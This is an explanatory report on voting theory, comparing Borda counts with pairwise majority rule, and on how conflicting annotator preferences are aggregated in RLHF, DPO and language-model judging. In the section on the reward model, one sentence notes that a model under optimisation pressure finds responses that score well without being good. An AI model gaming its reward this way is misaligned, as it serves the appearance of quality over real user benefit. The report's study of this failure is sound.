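# Borda Counts and Majority Winners When Preferences Cycle, and Their Use in Aligning Language Models

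## Background: rankings, majorities and how language models learn from comparisons

The Borda count and pairwise majority voting are two ways of combining many people's rankings of the same options into one result. The Borda count gives an option points for its position in each ranking and adds the points up. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time and counts how many people prefer each. The two methods often agree but can pick different winners from the same rankings. Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle, so that every option loses to some other option and no majority winner exists. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have worked on these difficulties since the eighteenth century.

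Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face them too. To improve a model, developers show people, called annotators, several of its responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Annotators often disagree, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because they have different views of what a good answer is. The developer still has to train one model, which will give some answer to the prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that when annotators really disagree, training on their judgments is not just statistical estimation but also a way of aggregating preferences, and so it settles trade-offs between competing values, usually without anyone spelling out how.

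### Forty-five rankings of three responses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a risky one, and the developer has three candidate responses. Response A is a short verdict. Response B is a long survey of the considerations on both sides. Response C asks the user for more detail before offering a view. Forty-five people rank all three:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
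|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | B | C |
| 16 | B | C | A |
| 11 | C | A | B |

The numbers come from *Social Choice*, a textbook chapter in which 45 students vote on exam topics; the chatbot responses are made up. A preference profile lists every voter's ranking of the same options, and this report calls this one the 45-voter profile. Every voter in it is consistent, meaning that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* includes this condition in its definition of a ranking.

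The 18 people who rank the responses ABC and the 11 who rank them CAB all prefer A to B, so A beats B by 29 votes to 16. The pairwise margin is the number of voters who prefer one option to another minus the number who prefer the reverse, which is 13 here.

| Contest | Who forms the majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | the groups of 18 and 11 | 29 to 16 | 13 |
| B over C | the groups of 18 and 16 | 34 to 11 | 23 |
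| C over A | the groups of 16 and 11 | 27 to 18 | 9 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that wins a majority vote against each other option. The 45-voter profile has none, because A loses to C, C loses to B and B loses to A, a pattern called a majority cycle. The cycle arises because each majority consists of different people, even though no individual's preferences are circular. Whichever response the model gives, a majority would have preferred a particular one of the others.

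The Borda score still produces an order. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Response A gets 18 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 47 points, B gets 50 and C gets 38. The pairwise table gives the same totals. For example, A has 29 votes against B and 18 against C, which add up to 47. The two calculations always match when everyone ranks everything, because the points an option gets from a voter equal the number of options that voter ranks below it. B has the highest Borda score even though 29 of the 45 people prefer A to B. If the developer had asked only for favourites, A would have come first with 18 votes.

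### From abbesses to academicians

Scholars discovered these methods, lost them and later rediscovered them. In *Blanquerna*, a novel of the 1280s by the Majorcan missionary and philosopher Ramon Llull, a group of nuns elects an abbess by comparing the candidates two at a time, which takes 36 comparisons for nine candidates. *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, by McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, also describes two shorter texts by Llull on elections. One gives a candidate a point for each contest won, whatever the margin. The other, from 1299, leaves some of the comparisons unused, which suggests to McLean and colleagues that Llull never noticed cycles. The only known copy of the 1299 text comes from the library of the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa, but Cusa's own scheme for electing the Holy Roman Emperor, from the early 1430s, is the Borda count with secret ballots.

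The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French naval officer and mathematician. *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* (Brian, 2008) shows from the archives of the Paris Academy of Sciences that Borda read his memoir on the method to the Academy on 21 July 1784, and that the Academy printed it in a delayed volume for 1781, the year that works on voting often give for it. Borda's stated complaint was about plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, although *Social Choice* presents his method as a response to majority cycles. In his example, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, 8 of 21 voters put candidate A first and the other 13 put A last. A wins on first places because B and C split the remaining votes 7 to 6, yet either of them would beat A by 13 to 8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who tire each other out and then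 lose to a weaker third. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, C gets 47, B 42 and A 37. Borda also proved that adding up the votes from all the pairwise contests gives the same result, and recommended the points because they take less work.

The Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, published a long book on voting in 1785. He counted the same pairwise contests as Borda but recorded only who won each one, not the vote totals. The book contains a cycle among 60 voters, who prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18 and C to A by 35 to 25. Condorcet proposed resolving such cycles by dropping the majorities with the least support, though Barnett reports that scholars have found his instructions vague. Brian finds no evidence in the documents of the debate between Borda and Condorcet that historians have sometimes imagined.

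Llull and Condorcet both treated a vote as an imperfect judgment about a question with a right answer, which for Llull was the will of God. On that view, disagreement is error, and voting averages it out. Cusa's electors came from different territories and wanted different things, and McLean and colleagues read his scheme as a way of aggregating interests. Standard methods for training language models follow Llull and Condorcet's view, mostly by default. According to Halpern and colleagues, these methods treat annotators as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth.

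### The reward model and the penalty

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further, in stages known together as post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Conflicting rankings arise in fine-tuning on preferences, for which the established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model.

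A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to predict which responses people prefer. To connect these numbers with comparisons, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model. For a given prompt, write r(y) for the reward of response y. The assumption is that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to another response z with probability

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

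The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. If one leads by 1, about 73% of annotators should prefer it, and if it leads by 2, about 88% should. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y the preferred response and z the rejected one, the training procedure computes a loss,

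log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

and adjusts the reward model to shrink the sum. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes cost far more than confident successes save.

The 45-voter profile does not fit the Bradley–Terry assumption. Rewards that match the first two contests exactly (29 to 16 for A over B, 34 to 11 for B over C) imply that 85% of people prefer A to C, but the actual figure is 40%. A reward model gives each option a single number, and numbers always form an order, so the rewards cannot reproduce the cycle. Under idealised conditions, they rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

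With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, and a language model under enough pressure finds responses that score well without being good, which is one of several failures that *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists for RLHF. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before preference training. Write p(y) for the probability that the model in training gives response y, and q(y) for the reference model's probability. The objective, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets it out, is to maximise

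average reward under p − β × KL(p, q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the responses that the model in training gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

If training reaches the exact optimum, p(y) is proportional to q(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and one has a reward higher by 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives the higher-reward response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives that response about 22,000 times as often as the other. A weak penalty can thus make a response with a modest lead in reward almost certain, and Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in aggregation can grow in the same way.

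### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective by a shorter route. It starts from the formula for the optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β × log(p(y)/q(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an expression that contains only the two language models:

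log(1 + e^−β[log(p(y)/q(y)) − log(p(z)/q(z))]).

The developer can now train the language model directly on the comparisons. *WildTrace* (2026) explains that DPO in effect makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss depends only on their relative likelihood, so it can fall even while both responses become less likely. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO requires neither training a reward model nor running a reinforcement-learning loop in which the model keeps generating new answers for scoring. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, DPO is much easier to implement than RLHF and has become a standard alternative for models with downloadable weights. But DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has the same problem with conflicting comparisons.

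The comparisons do not always come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the data for the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an open model. A heuristic supplied the preferences in 125,000 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000. The arithmetic of voting also applies to such data, but a claim that the result reflects what people want needs a separate argument.

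### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Pluralistic alignment means building AI systems that represent or serve differing human values rather than one averaged set. RLHF as described above compresses everyone's judgments into one reward for all users. Halpern and colleagues grant that this has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, but point out that in many contexts ideas of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures. A pluralistic system could offer several answers, adapt to the user or reflect the spread of opinion in a population. But not everything can be personalised. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, separate preferences that a system can adapt to each person from judgments that must affect all users. How to explain a maths problem seems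 to belong to the first group, and how to discuss a conspiracy theory perhaps to the second.

### How training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig also describe the limits of the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses, of which annotators see only a sample. Dai and Fleisig treat the prompt and response together as the "candidate", because the reward model has to score every combination of the two, although annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

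The ballots also differ. Social choice theorists commonly assume that every voter ranks every candidate, but an annotator typically compares two responses at a time and sees a small part of the data, and each response reaches only a few annotators. Twenty responses to one prompt make 190 pairs, so a complete set of rankings like the 45-voter profile is rare in practice. The annotators may also be a poor sample of the people the model will serve. *Large Language Models* notes that the pipeline of Ouyang and colleagues, an early and influential use of RLHF, relied on a narrow group of labelers and almost entirely English data.

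An election only has to produce a winner, but reward training has to produce a rule for scoring responses that nobody has judged. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalisation this requires: from judged responses to new ones, from the developer's prompts to users' prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population. Machine-learning researchers test generalisation by measuring how accurately a reward model predicts new comparisons. Social choice theorists instead ask whether a voting rule has certain properties, such as always electing the Condorcet winner when there is one. Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with generalisation and has neglected how to combine conflicting preferences. High accuracy does not settle how to combine them, because a reward model can predict the majority's choice very well whether or not the majority should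 prevail.

Dai and Fleisig adapt the Condorcet requirement from voting theory to reward models. If the population's average reward for one response exceeds that for another by more than some threshold, the reward model must also score the first response higher by more than that threshold. This version averages how strongly people prefer each response, while the original counts how many people prefer it, so the two can conflict. If two people prefer response A by 1 point each and a third prefers B by 5, the majority favours A but the average favours B. Whether a reward model is "Condorcet consistent" can therefore depend on which definition the writer is using.

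Finally, users interact with the language model, not with the reward model used to train it. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model can treat conflicting preferences reasonably and still lead to a language model that does not. In the 45-voter profile, response B leads A by only 50 Borda points to 47. Suppose the rewards follow that order and the reference model gives both responses equally often. If the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak enough, the trained model will choose B almost every time, even though 29 of the 45 voters prefer A.

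## Tallying the rankings two ways, and why the results disagree

The majority count and the Borda score both come from one table of pairwise votes. To build it, take every pair of options, count the voters who rank one above the other, and enter each count in the row of the option they prefer. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 45-voter profile gives this table:

| | Votes over A | Votes over B | Votes over C | Row total (Borda score) |
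|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 29 | 18 | 47 |
| B | 16 | – | 34 | 50 |
| C | 27 | 11 | – | 38 |

A Condorcet winner would have more than half the voters in every entry of its row, and no row here does. The Borda winner is the option with the largest row total. B comes first because its 34 votes over C make up for its only 16 over A. The Condorcet test checks each entry separately, so a large win over one option can't make up for a loss to another, but it also treats a win by one vote the same as a win by thirty.

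The two tallies can disagree even when a Condorcet winner exists, so their disagreement doesn't require a cycle like the one in this profile, where any choice overrules some majority.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet's 1785 book contains an example with three candidates and 81 voters. Thirty voters rank the candidates ABC, 29 BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB, one ACB and one CBA.

| | Votes over A | Votes over B | Votes over C | Borda score |
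|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 41 | 60 | 101 |
| B | 40 | – | 69 | 109 |
| C | 21 | 12 | – | 33 |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B still has the higher Borda score because it gets nine more votes against C than A does, which outweighs its one-vote loss to A.

B would still score higher than A under any other points scheme that gives more for a first place than for a second. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 first places and 31 second places, and each has 11 last places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to Condorcet, and *Social Choice* presents the example as his answer to Borda.

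The mathematician Donald Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, argued that the example supports Borda instead. He first sorted the 81 voters into groups. Thirty of them form a balanced block, with ten voters each for ABC, BCA and CAB, so every candidate comes first, second and last ten times each. Three more voters form a block with the cycle reversed, one each for ACB, CBA and BAC, which leaves 48 voters.

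| Group | Voters | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each of ABC, BCA, CAB | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 each of ACB, CBA, BAC | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 ABC and 28 BAC | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| Everyone | 81 | 41 | 40 |

If the voters in the two balanced blocks cancel each other out, the other 48 should decide, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. A has a majority over B because of the large block, which gives A a lead of ten over B, B a lead of ten over C, and C a lead of ten over A. The block doesn't affect the Borda scores, since each candidate gains ten in one contest and loses ten in another.

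### Splitting the margins

The same thing happens in every profile, even when the voters do not sort so neatly into groups. With three options, each pairwise margin is the difference between the two options' scores plus a constant, which is the same for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

To find the scores, add up an option's margins against the others and divide by the number of options:

s(X) = (sum of X's margins) / n.

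For each option X, s(X) is the average of X's row in the table of margins, counting X's contest with itself as zero. In the 45-voter profile, A beats B by 13, B beats C by 23 and C beats A by 9, so s(A) = (13 − 9)/3 = 4/3, s(B) = (23 − 13)/3 = 10/3 and s(C) = (9 − 23)/3 = −14/3. The circular part is the average of the three margins around the cycle, (13 + 23 + 9)/3 = 15.

| Contest | Margin | Difference in scores | Circular part |
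|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 13 | −2 | 15 |
| B over C | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| C over A | 9 | −6 | 15 |

On scores alone, B would beat A by 2. The circular part adds 15 in A's favour and produces the actual margin of 13.

The Borda ranking depends only on the scores. An option's Borda score equals the average Borda score plus half the sum of its margins. In this profile the average is 45, so A has 45 + 4/2 = 47, B has 45 + 10/2 = 50 and C has 45 − 14/2 = 38. The circular part cancels out of those sums because each option gains 15 against one opponent and loses 15 to the other. If 14 of the 45 people had instead ranked the options ACB, 19 BAC and 12 CBA, the circular part would be −15, which would reverse all three majorities, but the Borda scores would still be 47, 50 and 38.

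We can measure how much of the table the Borda count leaves out by comparing sums of squares. The margins give 169 + 529 + 81 = 779, the score differences give 4 + 64 + 36 = 104, and the circular part gives 3 × 225 = 675. The last two sums add up to the first because the score differences and the circular part are at right angles. If the three margins are the coordinates of a point in space, the score differences give the nearest point on the plane of margins that scores alone can produce, and the circular part is the perpendicular distance from that plane. About 87% of the squared total is therefore circular, and B's three-point lead in the Borda count comes from the other 13%.

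Saari proved that this split is unique for three options and that it accounts for every difference between the Borda ranking and the majority results. In a footnote, he mentions William Zwicker's work on when majority cycles occur, which apparently factors out the same balanced profiles.

The circular part can be nonzero even when all voters agree, so its size doesn't simply measure disagreement. As Saari points out, this happens with unanimous profiles. If every voter ranks the options ABC, each voter's margins round the circle are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −1 for C over A, which average 1/3 rather than 0. The average isn't 0 because A's win over C counts no more than A's win over B, even though C is two places below A. If we gave the options scores whose differences matched the margins of A over B and B over C, A would beat C by 2 rather than 1.

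The effect grows with the number of options. When everyone ranks n options identically, the part of the squared total that scores cannot explain is (n − 2)/(3n), which is 11% for three options and 30% for twenty. The 87% in the 45-voter profile is extreme, but if a developer found 30% among twenty responses, that would not be evidence of conflict.

### When the two winners differ

The split also gives an exact condition for when the two tallies disagree. Label three options X, Y and Z in order of their Borda scores. Let a be the gap between s(X) and s(Y), b the gap between s(Y) and s(Z), and k the size of the circular part.

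Suppose the circular part runs against the Borda order, so that it helps Y against X, Z against Y and X against Z. Y beats X once k exceeds a, and Z beats Y once k exceeds b. X always beats Z. There are four cases, leaving out exact ties:

- If k is smaller than both gaps, the majorities agree with the Borda ranking.
- If k is larger than b but smaller than a, Z moves above Y and X still wins under both methods.
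- If k is larger than a but smaller than b, Y is the Condorcet winner and X is the Borda winner.
- If k is larger than both gaps, the majorities form a cycle.

If the circular part instead runs in the same direction as the Borda order, it can reverse only the contest between X and Z. It does so when k exceeds a + b, which creates a cycle. These conditions restate a theorem of Saari's in terms of margins. They also imply that, with three options, a Condorcet winner that loses the Borda count always comes second in it.

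The Borda count and majority vote can disagree even when the majorities don't form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first, so blue beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2. Red still wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green.

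| Profile | Borda order | Gap a | Gap b | Circular part k | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 15 | cycle |
| 81 voters | B, A, C | 5.3 | 45.3 | 6.3 | A beats both others |
| Five voters | red, blue, green | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 | blue beats both others |

In Condorcet's example, the circular part makes up only 2.5% of the squared total, but A and B are so close that this is enough to make the two methods pick different winners. The overall share of circularity in a data set is therefore a poor guide to whether the winners will differ, since even a large circular part may affect only the order of the lowest-ranked options.

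Green changes who wins the Borda count in the five-person example, even though it is nobody's favourite. All five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green. Red therefore gains two more points than blue from the comparisons with green, which turns its 3–2 loss to blue into a one-point lead. Without green, the Borda count would be an ordinary two-option vote, and blue would win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the example to criticise RLHF, arguing that reward models rank responses as the Borda count does and so push a language model towards red.

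The difference between two options' Borda scores is the number of places between them on each ballot, added up over all voters, with a minus sign where the order is reversed. In *Voting Rules*, Procaccia and Singh (2026) give an example in which two voters rank four options *abcd* and a third ranks them *bcda*. The first two voters each put *a* one place above *b*, and the third puts *b* three places above *a*, so *b* wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, although two of the three voters rank *a* first.

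This result seems reasonable if a gap of three places shows a stronger preference than a gap of one. But the third voter may be nearly indifferent among all four options, and the size of the gap depends on which other options are on the list.

### How low a Condorcet winner can finish

The two methods can disagree only to a limited extent, because a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score. With V voters and n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise contests with V votes in each. Dividing the total number of votes by n gives an average Borda score of V(n − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than V/2 votes in each of its n − 1 contests, so its Borda score is more than V(n − 1)/2.

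In Condorcet's example the average is 81 and A has 101. In the five-person example the average is 5 and blue has 6. The same reasoning shows that a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option by majority vote, always scores below average. So a Condorcet winner can never come last in the Borda count and always finishes above a Condorcet loser. A developer who drops every response that scores at or below the average will never drop the Condorcet winner, and some voting rules use this property.

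The Borda count guarantees only that a candidate who beats every other candidate one-on-one scores above average, and that one who loses to every other scores below average. They may not finish first and last. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example with 21 voters and four candidates, the average Borda score is 31.5. Candidate C beats each of the others and scores 38, but B, who loses to C by one vote and beats D by 21 to 0, scores 44. Candidate A loses to each of the others but scores 24, more than D's 20.

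With more candidates, a Condorcet winner can finish much further down. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that for any number of candidates m ≥ 3, there is a profile in which at least m − 2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner. This holds for every method that awards points by position, including the Borda count. Among twenty responses, the one that beats all the others head to head could come nineteenth.

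### More options and missing comparisons

With more than three options, a single circular number no longer suffices, because different triples can have circles of different sizes. The scores still have the same formula. They are the numbers whose differences come closest to the margins, in the sense of minimising

the sum over all pairs of (margin(X, Y) − (s(X) − s(Y)))².

When voters have compared every pair, the solution is the row average, and the options come out in Borda order. This formulation also works when some pairs are missing, as long as the remaining comparisons link all the options together. Jiang and colleagues used it to generalise the Borda count to incomplete data in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), and the method is now known as HodgeRank. It can handle data in which most comparisons are missing, which makes it relevant to language models, since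 annotators rarely judge every pair of responses.

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang and colleagues divide whatever the scores fail to explain into two parts. The curl consists of cycles within triples of options, like the one in the 45-voter profile. The harmonic part consists of longer cycles that do not break down into triples. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by a margin of 5, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so they explain none of the margins. No triple has data for all three pairs, so the whole cycle is harmonic. If annotators filled in the two missing comparisons, the scores and the curl would account for all the margins. Jiang and colleagues also caution that the harmonic part offers little help in finding the few comparisons that cause the inconsistency.

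Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to language models that act as judges in *Can LLMs Rank?*. They had models choose between pairs of people who needed emergency housing or hospital treatment. They then counted circular triads, which are triples in which the model prefers the first case to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. They describe this count as a summary of the curl and say that a judge with almost no circular triads has negligible curl.

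If each choice counts as a win by 1, the number of circular triads is a better measure of contradictory choices than the curl, which is the sum of the margins round a triple. The curl is 3 for a circular triad, but it is still 1 or −1 for a perfectly consistent triple, for the same reason that a unanimous electorate has a circular part. The curl measures how far the margins depart from differences between scores, and they can do so even when no choices contradict each other.

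### The dispute over balanced blocks

Whenever the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner differ, the circular part is responsible, and Saari argues that this part should have no influence on the result. If he is right, the Borda count's ability to reject a Condorcet winner, which critics usually hold against it, is a point in its favour.

Saari's main reason is symmetry. Take three voters who rank ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option comes first once, second once and last once. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same three ballots back. Nothing in them favours any option, so the fair result is a three-way tie. Saari compares this with a vote between two options. If A wins 20 to 18, we can pair off 18 voters from each side and let the remaining two decide. Likewise, we should be able to set aside every balanced block and let the remaining voters decide.

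Another argument is that judging the contests one pair at a time discards the information that each voter's preferences are consistent. The pairwise table for these three voters shows 2 to 1 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Three people with circular preferences could produce the same table if two of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A and the third had the reverse preferences. A circular result would summarize those people's preferences accurately. Saari finds four combinations of ballots besides the balanced block that fit the table, and each includes at least one person with circular preferences. On this view, the cycle reflects the preferences of such hypothetical people rather than those of the actual voters.

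This second argument adds less than it seems to, because the Borda score also comes from the pairwise table and so cannot separate the two kinds of voters either. Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, notes that the Borda count, when applied to circular preferences, cancels them and leaves a tie. If the voters really did have circular preferences, the Borda count would therefore give a tie where Saari regards a cycle as the natural result. It gives the right answer for consistent voters only if a balanced block ought to count as a tie, and the reason for counting it as one is again symmetry.

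Defenders of majority rule can agree that a balanced block voting alone has no winner, since majority voting does not produce one either, but they object to deleting the block when other people are voting too. Pairing off opponents in a two-way vote removes one vote from each side, whereas deleting one voter each for ABC, BCA and CAB removes two votes for A over B and only one for B over A.

In Condorcet's example, cancelling the blocks removes 33 voters, of whom 21 prefer A to B and 12 prefer B to A. This turns a 41 to 40 majority for A into a 28 to 20 majority for B. By contrast, removing a pair of exactly opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, takes one vote from each side of every pairwise contest, so it changes neither the pairwise margins nor the gaps between Borda scores.

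Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no voting rule can satisfy both camps. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner will sometimes change the winner when a balanced block joins the electorate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks ABC and two rank BAC, so B is the Condorcet winner. If a balanced block of six joins, with two voters each for ABC, BCA and CAB, the Condorcet winner becomes A, who now beats both B and C by 5 to 4.

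Suppose a developer collected these rankings in two batches. Under majority rule, one batch favours B, the other has no winner, and the pooled data favour A. A supporter of the Borda count would see this as a defect in majority rule. A supporter of majority rule would reply that four of the six people in the second batch prefer A to B, and that the developer should expect their votes to count.

The 45-voter profile challenges the symmetry argument more than Condorcet's example does. It contains eleven balanced blocks of ABC, BCA and CAB. Deleting them leaves seven voters who rank ABC and five who rank BCA. A is now the first choice of a majority and beats both other responses by 7 to 5, but B still wins the Borda count by 17 points to 14.

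Cancelling real voters is not enough to make the majority agree with the Borda count here. We must also accept that adding a balanced block changes nothing, and then add four blocks, each with one ACB, one CBA and one BAC voter. With those twelve imaginary voters included, B beats A by 13 to 11 and beats C by 16 to 8. Anyone who holds that adding or removing balanced blocks never matters must therefore choose B. But someone who thinks the developer should answer only to the people who gave their rankings can reasonably refuse to add imaginary voters, because A beats B by 29 to 16 among all 45 people and by 7 to 5 among the 12 who remain after every possible cancellation.

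## Checking whether a cycle is real

A table of comparisons can show a majority cycle even when the population has none. Chance can reverse the result of a close contest, individual annotators can contradict themselves, and people can answer different questions without anyone noticing. Adding annotators will settle a close contest, and repeating questions will expose inconsistent annotators. Neither will remove a real majority cycle, in which consistent people answer the same question and disagree.

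### The data a test needs

Testing for a majority cycle requires several people who have all judged the same responses, and large preference data sets often lack them. According to *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), the training data in HPSv2, a collection of human judgments on AI-generated images, has only one annotator for each comparison.

When each pair has only one label, the "majority" is one person's answer, so three labels that form a cycle are very weak evidence that the majorities form one. If a developer picks one voter at random for each of the three pairs in the 45-voter profile, the answers form a cycle only about 33% of the time, even though the majorities do form one. In Condorcet's example of 81 voters, where A beats both other candidates, the same procedure gives a cycle 17% of the time. Answering by coin toss would give one 25% of the time.

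Collecting more labels per pair makes the margins more reliable. But if different people judge each pair, the developer can't tell whether individuals have circular preferences or consistent rankings that conflict with each other, because, as Saari pointed out, both can produce exactly the same table. To tell them apart, the developer needs the same people to judge all three pairs or to rank the responses.

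### Resampling the 45 voters

Given such rankings, a simple test shows how much a cycle depends on who happened to take part:

1. Draw 45 rankings at random from the 45, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Work out the three majorities again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the same cycle appears.

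The draws should be of whole rankings, not single comparisons, because one person's answers belong together.

We can calculate the result exactly for the 45-voter profile. Only the ABC voters prefer A to C, only the BCA voters prefer B to A, and only the CAB voters prefer C to B. So the cycle breaks only if one of these groups makes up at least 23 of the 45 draws.

| Result of the resample | Share of resamples |
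|---|---|
| Same cycle | 89.0% |
| A beats both others | 8.6% |
| B beats both others | 2.3% |
| C beats both others | 0.01% |

A cycle needs all three majorities, so the evidence for it is only as good as the evidence for the weakest one, which here is C's 27 to 18 win over A. If the wider population were evenly split between A and C, a sample of 45 would favour C by at least this much about 12% of the time. The cycle is therefore likely, but not established by the usual 5% standard. If 90 people had divided in the same proportions, the 12% would fall to just under 4%.

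All this assumes that the 45 people are a sample from a larger population. If they are the only people who will ever use the model, there is no sampling error and the cycle is real. Resampling also can't correct for an unrepresentative panel, since it only redraws from the same people.

Small panels have a stricter limit. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three majorities get at most two votes per person in total, and the smallest can't exceed two-thirds of the voters. With 17 people, the smallest majority is therefore at most 11 votes to 6. If the population were evenly split, a given side would get at least 11 votes 17% of the time. The smallest panel in which a three-way cycle could meet the 5% standard has 30 people. With fewer, a developer can't be confident about any particular cycle, but can still count cycles over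 many prompts and compare the total with what chance would produce.

### Judges who contradict themselves

One person can also give circular answers. The statisticians Kendall and Smith devised a measure for this, which Pokharel and colleagues apply to language models. Suppose a judge compares every pair among n items, and item i wins w(i) of its comparisons. The number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over items of w(i)(w(i) − 1)/2.

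The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads in a judge's choices and T_max is the largest number possible. For n responses, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. With four responses that win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the judge has no circular triads and a coefficient of 1. If they win 2, 2, 1 and 1, the judge has two circular triads, the maximum, and a coefficient of 0. Choosing by coin toss would produce one circular triad on average.

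A judge with a high coefficient can still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could follow a new random order on every run and be perfectly consistent within each one, while another could repeat the same cycle on every run. In their tests on housing and emergency-room cases, Llama models were the most consistent within a run, but Qwen models gave the most stable rankings from one run to the next. Checking for both problems requires asking the same questions twice.

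Careful people may rarely contradict themselves on short lists. Zhu and colleagues had professional designers compare four images two at a time and found no circular triads in any designer's answers. However, the designers kept comparing until their ranking had settled, so the procedure may have removed some contradictions. Asking each person for a ranking rules out contradictions, so a majority cycle among rankings can't come from individuals' circular answers, although careless rankings still add noise.

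Models that act as judges sometimes contradict themselves. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three older models choose between long answers to questions. GPT-4o made circular choices in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. The paper counts a case only if two of the choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, that the third could close into a circle, so a judge choosing at random would fail about half the time.

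Developers usually treat such contradictions as noise around a single ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open models. Each model compared every pair among 50 items on four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and swapped the order of the options.

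If a model has one score per item and adds independent noise to each score before choosing, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this condition and compared the result with the shortfall in data simulated from a single noisy ordering. They rejected the single ordering in nearly all cases, and the inconsistency remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

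The condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time violates it without having a cycle. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

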